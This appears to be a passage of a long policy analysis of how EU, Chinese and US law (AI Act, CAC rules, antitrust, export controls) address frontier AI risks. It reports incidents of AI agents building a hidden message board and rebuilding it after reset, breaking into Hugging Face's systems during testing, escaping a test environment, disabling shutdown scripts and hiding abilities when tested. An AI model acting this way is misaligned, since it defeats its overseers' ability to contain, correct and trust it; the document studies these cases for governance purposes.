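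Küsters wants the Commission to create a clear channel for reporting incidents that occur during testing before release, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The Commission could probably get the Code's signatories to agree to such reports, but it could not impose them on other companies, because guidance can't override the exemption in Article 2(8).

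### Fundamental rights and whole systems

Many lawyers think a product safety law is badly suited to protecting rights. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. An engineer can estimate how often a lift will fail, but it's much less clear how to put a number on an unfair trial or a loss of dignity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) reply that protecting rights is compatible with measuring risk in numbers if regulators start with the severity of the harm and weigh it against the system's purpose. The Act already does something like this when it bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

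They concede that nobody has published an official method for the calculation, and they warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that choose their own method pick measurements that put a system in a lower category. A provider can already decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, and so avoid most of the duties. The Omnibus kept the duty to document that decision but simplified the accompanying registration.

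Kretschmer and colleagues would rely more on liability, so that companies pay when their systems break the law. They doubt that human overseers can check enough of an AI system's output, or react fast enough, to prevent harm. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025.

Other critics think the Act focuses too much on individual models. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how software, people and organisations together cause accidents. He argues that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because safety depends on the whole system around it. Hacker and colleagues make a related point from finance, where crises spread through the links between banks. They think the DSA handles systemic risk better than the AI Act, which ties the term to the most advanced models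 and so overlooks failures that arise when many ordinary models interact.

The Hugging Face incident supports much of this. According to Küsters, the agents built their message board out of an internal tool for distributing code. OpenAI found the board, reset it and closed the security holes, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Impossible tasks, a flawed scoring system and poor isolation contributed. Evaluating a single agent might have revealed little.

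The Act's defenders can answer that a law has to bind someone, and only the developer can change the model. The Code also covers more than the model itself, since signatories must consider the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. Concentrating on the most advanced models is sensible for loss of control, because weaker models are less able to evade their operators. That focus is harder to justify for discrimination or false information, which are among the main examples Hacker and colleagues use.

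Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, trace such problems to how the Act defines its subject. In their view, its definition of an AI system mainly establishes which technology falls under regulators' jurisdiction and does little to help identify what might go wrong. They would break AI products down into decision models, data and interfaces, and list the problems that can arise in each. They probably overstate this weakness, because the Act's bans and its list of sensitive purposes are fairly specific about harm. Their criticism applies better to the rules on general-purpose models, where legislators first decided which models to cover and left most of the detail about dangers to the Code.

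Tomić and Štimac expect lawmakers to improve their definition of the problem as they learn more. The EU has already revised the Act once, with new deadlines, new bans and more power for the AI Office. But the dispute over internal use depends on the wording about systems put into service and models placed on the market, which the revision did not change.

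## China: generative AI regulated through control of online content

China's government changes its rules on AI much faster than the EU does. Three sets of binding rules took effect between March 2022 and August 2023, the last less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet content regulator, led on all three. If early framings last mainly because laws are hard to amend, they should be weakest in China.

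### From news feeds to AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is an office of both the Communist Party and the government. In 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, gave it authority over online content nationwide, and the 2017 Cybersecurity Law gave it a coordinating role in network security. AI strategy belonged mainly to the science ministry. The researcher Matt Sheehan told the China Media Project that, before ChatGPT, the science ministry was the only part of the government to refer to humans losing control of AI. He describes AI regulation from 2021 to mid-2023 as "a public opinion management issue".

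*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the CAC's involvement and the first rules back to Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. The Party wanted to control which stories people saw, and Toutiao's algorithm was reducing that control. For the CAC, regulating recommendation algorithms was an extension of its existing work, and the resulting rules don't contain the term "artificial intelligence".

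Other groups then added their own concerns. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous schedules, and the resulting public outcry led to provisions on fair pay and rest. The final rules also restrict price discrimination. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator also signed the final version.

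### What each set of rules took from the last

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms created an algorithm registry. A company must file basic information and a security self-assessment if its algorithm can affect public opinion or has "social mobilization capabilities". The CAC had used almost the same test in 2018 for forums, blogs, live streams and similar services, so the test that brings AI under regulation was written for places where people post and gather online.

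The second set of rules, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Face-swap videos prompted the rules, but technology companies persuaded officials to drop the more alarming word "deepfakes". The rules kept the registry and extended it to companies that supply the technology to others. They also required providers to review prompts and outputs, label content that might mislead people, and assess security before offering certain tools, such as those that edit faces or voices.

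ChatGPT appeared five days after officials signed the deep synthesis rules. The CAC published a draft on generative AI in April 2023, and the final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. The measures gave the agency, which had mostly dealt with posts, influence over how companies build models. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and use lawfully obtained training data. Providers of services that can affect public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms under the 2022 rules. When a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, report it to the authorities and fix the problem, for instance by retraining the model.

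China layered new rules on top of older ones, which stayed in force. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls this approach iterative because officials who find a regulation inadequate issue another to fill the gaps, reusing the tools they already have.

### Tests before launch

The Interim Measures don't explain how to assess a chatbot. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied the details in a technical document in February 2024. A national standard with largely similar tests followed in 2025.

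The 2024 document requires a company to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must then build a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. Staff put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

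In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

The company submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the file to Beijing. Officially this is registration, and China's law on administrative licences does not allow a ministry to create a licensing system through its own rules. In practice, though, companies treat registration as permission. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public only after official clearance in August 2023. The CAC counted 302 registered generative AI services by the end of 2024.

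The public learns little from this testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run other tests privately.

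None of the 31 risks is about a model escaping its operator's control. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A model could pass every question in the Chinese content tests and still get around a testing environment in this way.

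### Systems the public cannot use

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. They therefore do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research or a service sold only abroad.

The April 2023 draft had no such express exclusion. Scholars and companies criticised the draft as too strict, and the final version was milder in several places. For example, companies must now take effective measures to improve the accuracy of training data, whereas the draft would have made them guarantee it. A wish to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones probably explains the exclusion at least as well as the content framing does. But the framing made the exclusion an easy concession, because a model that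 the public never sees can't affect public opinion much.

In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued ethics review measures that do cover research and development, whether or not anything is released. Outside experts must recheck the ethics review of certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk, a category that could include some dangerous AI agents. Algorithms that can mobilise public opinion also need this second review, so the content regulator's concern appears even in research policy. The reviews rely heavily on committees inside the institutions doing the research, which makes them a weak check on a company determined to go ahead.

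### Loss of control as guidance

The CAC's own policy documents began to mention loss of control in September 2024, when TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC guidance. The framework did not rule out a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

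TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further and treats some of these dangers as already present. It describes models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, and others that hid their abilities after recognising a test. It also cites models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. This last example closely matches the Hugging Face incident two months earlier, although the framework names no company. The preface warns that AI's ability to improve itself may take its development beyond what humans can predict and control.

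The organisations that wrote the framework help explain how the subject reached the CAC. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it with research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, including the CAC's own data and technology centre. These are largely cybersecurity specialists, who are used to dealing with problems like an AI that breaks into computers. The CAC therefore has a second source of expertise, which Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, lacks in this area. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think the framework may preview later standards and rules, but note the Party's "unwavering focus" on content in the 2025 version.

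None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the latest a benchmark that regulators may follow. Chinese officials can give such a document considerable practical force, as they did with the content tests. But those tests were backed by a binding rule and a registration that a company could fail to get, and the framework has neither.

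### What is binding

The most important legal change since 2023 is the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. China's legislature passed it, so it ranks above anything the CAC issues. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article imposes no new duties on developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

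Other binding rules have followed the older pattern. Measures in force since September 2025 build on the deep synthesis rules and require visible or embedded labels on AI-generated content. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI services that imitate human companionship. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that these measures bar virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reported that large developers had begun switching off AI characters before the measures took effect on 15 July. The harms covered go well beyond political content to include emotional dependence, but the rules still apply to services that people talk to.

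| Text | In force or published | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-algorithm rules | March 2022 | Binding | What people see online, with added rights for users and workers |
| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Binding | False or politically sensitive synthetic content |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Content produced for the public |
| Security tests for generative AI | 2024, revised 2025 | Recommended standard, used in registration | Training data and answers |
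| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | A broad list that includes loss of control |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Undisclosed AI content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | National law; the AI clause sets policy | Support for AI, and its supervision |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidelines | Security and "operational loss of control" |
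| Measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence and harm to minors |

The guidelines on agents come closest to a rule about control. The Straits Times reports that they call on developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and would leave final decisions to users. They are more specific than the framework but, as guidelines, carry less legal weight than the measures on chatbots and companions.

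If a Chinese company had run OpenAI's July test, the Interim Measures would not have applied, because the main model was an internal prototype. The Cybersecurity Law would have been more useful, because it forbids individuals and organisations to break into other people's networks and requires network operators to secure their systems and report incidents. The CAC could probably have investigated after the attack, but it is less clear that an intrusion nobody ordered would count as the company's own. The law also does not specifically require companies to contain an agent before testing it.

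### Fast revision with the same tools

The CAC replaced its vocabulary in less than a year, which can be taken as evidence that its first definition did little to limit later rules. In *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (2025), Neuillé argues that ChatGPT made the deep synthesis rules obsolete within days, and that the CAC had to start again with the more familiar term "generative AI".

The vocabulary was the easiest part of the rules to change. In Neuillé's example, officials updated what the law covers, which is the first element of a statutory hook. The registry, the security assessment, the public-opinion test and the CAC's leading role all remained. The 2025 draft of the companion rules again relied on security assessments and algorithm registration.

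The content-control framing may have survived because the Party still wants what it wanted in 2022, so its survival doesn't prove that it limited later rules. The Party plainly cares about content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a CAC campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the state security minister, Chen Yixin, calls AI-generated rumours a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security", though he also worries about cyberattacks and data leaks.

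Loss of control over AI is a better test, because leaders want something that the old tools don't provide. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". By then the government had recognised the risk in official guidance for almost two years, but it had issued no binding rule on it as detailed as the companion rules, which took less than seven months from draft to enforcement. China makes rules quickly when a danger arises in a public service that the CAC already supervises.

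Part of the difference comes from the low priority given to loss of control. *AI Safety in China* reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 addressed data leaks and hallucinations. The government also wants its AI companies to grow, and strict limits on research would slow them.

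The legal system also limits what the CAC can require. The CAC can quickly write rules that apply existing laws, but a licence for training or testing dangerous models would need a national law or a State Council regulation. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court noted that China still had no dedicated AI law, and issued 24 articles telling judges how to apply existing laws to AI disputes. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. One group of scholars has proposed a law with a separate AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, which would replace the current framework and take the lead on AI away from the CAC.

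## Competition law: when safety agreements between AI companies look like collusion

Data protection and online safety law may leave an authority with no power over a dangerous AI system. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, may instead forbid companies to do something that would make AI safer. In mid-2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it would expect to slow or pause its most advanced work if its main rivals verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a deal. In September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, alleging that the companies had made one.

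### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, when companies such as Standard Oil were combining to control prices and output. Section 1 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary business partnerships, so courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. A few kinds of agreement, mainly price fixing and limits on output between direct competitors, are illegal "per se", so the court will not consider any justification. Customers and competitors harmed by a violation can sue for three times their loss.

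Judges have some reason to distrust rivals who say they are cooperating for the public good. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay fitting them. The carmakers settled without admitting this. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. A jury found that the steel-pipe makers had broken antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let the verdict stand.

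The most important precedent for AI is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that judges applying the rule of reason ask only how an agreement affects competition, and that anyone who thinks competition itself is too dangerous must persuade Congress. The Court added that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all hurt people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Sherman Act.

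The relevant element of a statutory hook here is which harms the law covers. The Sherman Act covers harm to competition, but not harm that competition causes by pushing companies to move too fast. Some judges have been more flexible. In 1993 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities to award financial aid only to students who needed it. But those benefits included a wider choice of university for poorer students, which is close to an ordinary benefit of competition.

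### The European exception

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit production and agreements to limit "technical development", which are a greater problem for AI companies. In 2021, the European Commission relied on the "technical development" wording to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

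Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains a written exception. An agreement is lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- Competition survives in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999 the Commission applied this exception to washing machine makers who had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The companies accounted for more than 95% of European sales, and the agreement removed some of the cheapest machines from the shops. The Commission approved it anyway, partly because it estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. An American court would have had trouble giving that benefit any weight.

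### Two laboratories agree to pause

Suppose two leading AI laboratories agree that, until both have adequate safeguards, neither will train a model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. Each lets an inspector check its data centres.

An American court would first look for an agreement. A signed contract is enough, whereas a laboratory that pauses on its own has made no agreement and is safe. The court would then decide whether the pause was illegal per se. Felstead thinks it might be, because formally the laboratories have promised each other not to develop or release products. The laboratories' best reply is that courts usually reserve the per se rule for familiar kinds of agreement, and a pause triggered by a safety test isn't one.

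If the court accepted that reply, it would apply the rule of reason. The plaintiffs would try to show that customers were getting weaker models, or getting them later. The laboratories would then need to justify the agreement by its benefits to competition, and after *Professional Engineers* a bare claim that the models were dangerous would probably fail. They could say that customers want AI they can trust, and that no company can provide it without losing business to rivals that do less safety work. The plaintiffs could answer that a less restrictive arrangement would be enough, such as sharing test results and letting each laboratory decide for itself.

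The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. The risk is small if each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. It is greatest if the developers sign a formal agreement. It falls between the two if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. That version is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause credible are also the best evidence of an agreement between the companies.

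In the EU, the pause would probably count as a restriction by object, so the Commission would not have to prove an actual effect on the market. The laboratories would then have to show that they met the four conditions. Avoiding a catastrophe would benefit users along with everyone else, which helps with the second condition, but the laboratories would need evidence of how likely the catastrophe was. They could argue that the pause was indispensable because neither would stop alone. The last condition looks easier to meet, since they would still compete on price and on every model below the limit. The outcome is uncertain, but the EU exception at least lets the laboratories argue that the pause has safety benefits.

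Other forms of cooperation are much safer:

| Arrangement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to pause above a set capability | Possibly illegal per se; otherwise the rule of reason, with safety a weak defence | Probably a restriction by object, but lawful if it meets the four conditions |
| Sharing safety test results | Rule of reason; low risk if companies leave out prices and release plans | Usually lawful with the same precautions |
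| Following a common technical standard | Rule of reason; low risk if the process is open and no group of rivals controls it | Usually lawful if the process is open and the standard voluntary |

Sharing the results of failed tests or adopting a common testing method differs from agreeing to a pause because each laboratory still decides for itself what to build. But a "standard" that forbade anyone to release a model above a certain capability would raise the same problems as a pause.

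### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The subscribers want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

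*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They seek triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or secret minutes. The complaint doesn't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

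Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior staff at several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

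The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and several chief executives can say that AI should slow down without promising each other to do it. Courts also protect joint lobbying of the government, and that protection covers much of what Amodei proposed. The subscribers must also show a loss, which will be hard unless they can point to improvements that the companies would otherwise have made.

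The statements aren't harmless just because they were public, though. In 2006 the FTC, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, accused the advertising company Valassis of using a conference call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. No ruling in the *Buist* case had become public by early December 2026.

### The argument over a waiver

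Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI could start without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier, according to Stan. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

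Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they were talking about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and its rivals can compare test methods and results without a waiver, as long as they keep commercial plans out of the discussion. An agreement on how fast to develop new models may need one.

The government has shown little interest in helping. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. By then the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about an exemption much broader than the narrow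 waiver in Amodei's essay. Some critics of big business agree with the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned of the "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may not allow agencies to weigh safety against harm to competition. Only one of the published answers was open to an exemption. The Chamber chose the panel, so their answers may not represent the profession, but it is notable that a business group's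 own experts showed so little enthusiasm for an exemption.

### Ways through existing law

The safest route is for the government to set the limit. A company that obeys a law requiring it to stop training at a certain capability has not conspired with anyone. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Several bills before Congress in late 2026 would have let the government restrict dangerous models.

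Companies can also ask for approval in advance. In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2020 the Department cleared plans by drug companies to share information about manufacturing Covid-19 antibody treatments, and several of the Chamber's experts thought such a letter would suit AI safety. But these letters don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so one could not have prevented the *Buist* lawsuit. A waiver couldn't have prevented it either, if "waiver" means only a promise by federal agencies not to sue.

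The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, later extended to production and to standards bodies, also gives joint research ventures some protection against private plaintiffs. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government face single instead of triple damages. Two laboratories could rely on the Act when testing models together for dangerous behaviour, but it would not protect an agreement to pause development, because it generally excludes promises to limit a partner's other research.

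The Defense Production Act of 1950 may come closest to what Amodei wants. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it for an AI pause would mean treating loss of control over AI as a threat to national defence, and require support from an administration that had already called the companies' request self-serving.

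The US has had no general guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center wanted guidance on safety testing and standards, among other things. Such guidance would mostly protect the cooperation that is already least risky.

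### Teachout's case against immunity

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes any immunity. She sees the request as part of a pattern, since AI companies also seek a special regulator and freedom from state laws. She thinks they learned this from Section 230, which for three decades led technology investors to expect that a new technology gets its own rules. If AI companies really are building products capable of mass destruction, she argues, exempting them from ordinary law is the last thing to do.

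She argues that ordinary law already restrains dangerous businesses. Investors avoid products that could bring ruinous lawsuits, and securities law requires a company to disclose serious risks before it sells shares to the public. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to reveal dangers that regulators had missed. State attorneys general and private citizens can sue too, so an industry with undue influence over federal agencies can still be taken to court. Companies can share safety information without colluding, she says, whereas a legal cartel would escape the usual pressure of liability and concentrate political power. For example, companies that agree on a low safety standard could make each other harder to sue, because juries judge carelessness partly by what the rest of an industry does.

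The case for a narrow exemption from competition law starts from the race between laboratories. Felstead argues that each laboratory may keep going because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, even if all would be better off stopping. If one company stops alone, the others continue and only the order of the race changes. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory stopped. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that would prevent companies from using a safety agreement as cover for ordinary collusion.

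Teachout is persuasive against a broad exemption, and the carmakers' pollution research is a good example of what she fears. Her confidence in liability is less convincing for loss of control, because lawsuits usually follow damage and a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Investors had also kept funding the race despite the lawsuits already under way. But these arguments support legal limits on AI development more than they support letting the companies set limits among themselves. A law would stop the race without requiring anyone to trust a cartel, and Amodei seems to have moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concentrates on principles for legislation and on steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

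### Legal barrier or caution?

American law probably blocks one important safety measure, a binding agreement between leading laboratories to stop at a set capability without a government mandate. No court has ruled on such an agreement, but *Professional Engineers* rules out the most natural defence, that the agreement protects public safety. The 1890 framing therefore limits safety policy, and better drafting of the agreement could reduce that limit but probably not remove it.

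Much of the rest is due to companies' caution. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, says most of the harm from legal uncertainty comes from deterring projects that nobody hears about. It cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only publicly released models. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but the companies may also have wanted to keep unreleased models from a competitor. Caution is reasonable, because a company that would eventually win could still spend years in court facing triple damages. Miller nevertheless argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and OpenAI's talks with its rivals support this argument.

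Antitrust law is only one obstacle to a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. Congress could remove the legal barrier by passing a mandatory limit or a narrow exemption, and the administration could at least issue guidance. Neither had done so by early December 2026, more because of politics than because of the Sherman Act.

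## Export controls and public nuisance: older American laws applied to frontier AI in 2026

While Congress argued over new AI legislation in 2026, other officials applied existing laws to AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals, to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face under its consumer protection law and public nuisance, a claim dating from medieval England. The export restrictions lasted 18 days. The lawsuit could last for years, but it concerns how OpenAI tests models before release, which most older laws don't cover.

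### Deemed exports

Congress set up lasting peacetime export controls in 1949 to keep American technology from the Soviet bloc. Under the current statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Whether a licence is required depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Deliberate violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

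American export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, because a visiting engineer could learn it in an American laboratory and take that knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover releases to permanent residents or refugees.

The June order depended on users' nationality, although the department's stated concern was security, because the department has no general power over dangerous software. It can act only on exports, so it had to treat the danger as one of access by foreigners. Nationality is a poor way to sort users if the concern is misuse. A rule based on it would shut out a Canadian nurse but not an American criminal who wanted to use a model to attack a hospital's computers.

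Such a rule is also hard to apply to a service that people join with an email address and a bank card. Software companies had a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of strong encryption. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else. Many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to download. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message encrypted with the weaker version.

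### The order to Anthropic

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to the two models, citing national security risks. Anthropic announced the order the same day. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

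The most basic legal doubt is whether using a chatbot is an export. Someone who types a question into Claude receives text, while the model's code and weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not in itself an export, because the provider sends the customer no software or technology. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the 2018 Act, which suggests that many members thought the Act did not already cover it, but the bill did not become law.

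The government could answer that a model's replies may contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a military component. That argument justifies controls on some replies more easily than on a whole model. The department can also restrict services that Americans provide to foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence, but that power depends on what the customer is doing, so foreign nationality alone is not enough.

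Free speech is another difficulty. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies deserve similar protection.

Anthropic would have had trouble getting a judge to resolve any of this quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally lets courts overturn a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from it. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or is plainly outside the statute, but such claims are harder to win.

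The dispute ended in negotiation instead. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns with Anthropic's cooperation (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the negotiations as informal and cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary rule. A deal over two models also gives other developers little idea of what would make their own models acceptable.

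The export framing may have mattered less than the administration's general influence over AI companies. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI that same month to limit the release of its next model, and that restriction ended within weeks too. If an informal request had much the same result as a formal order, the wording of the 2018 Act explains the form of the order better than why Anthropic complied.

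Export law can apply to a model nobody has released, which is an unusual strength in dealing with loss of control. A company that gives controlled source code or technology to a foreign employee has made a deemed export, even if the model never goes on sale. An agent that copied controlled model weights to a server abroad might also cause an unlicensed export, and the department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. But breaking into another company's servers exports nothing, so the law would have given the department no clear power over the Hugging Face attack. The law also doesn't require a developer to contain an agent that stays within the country.

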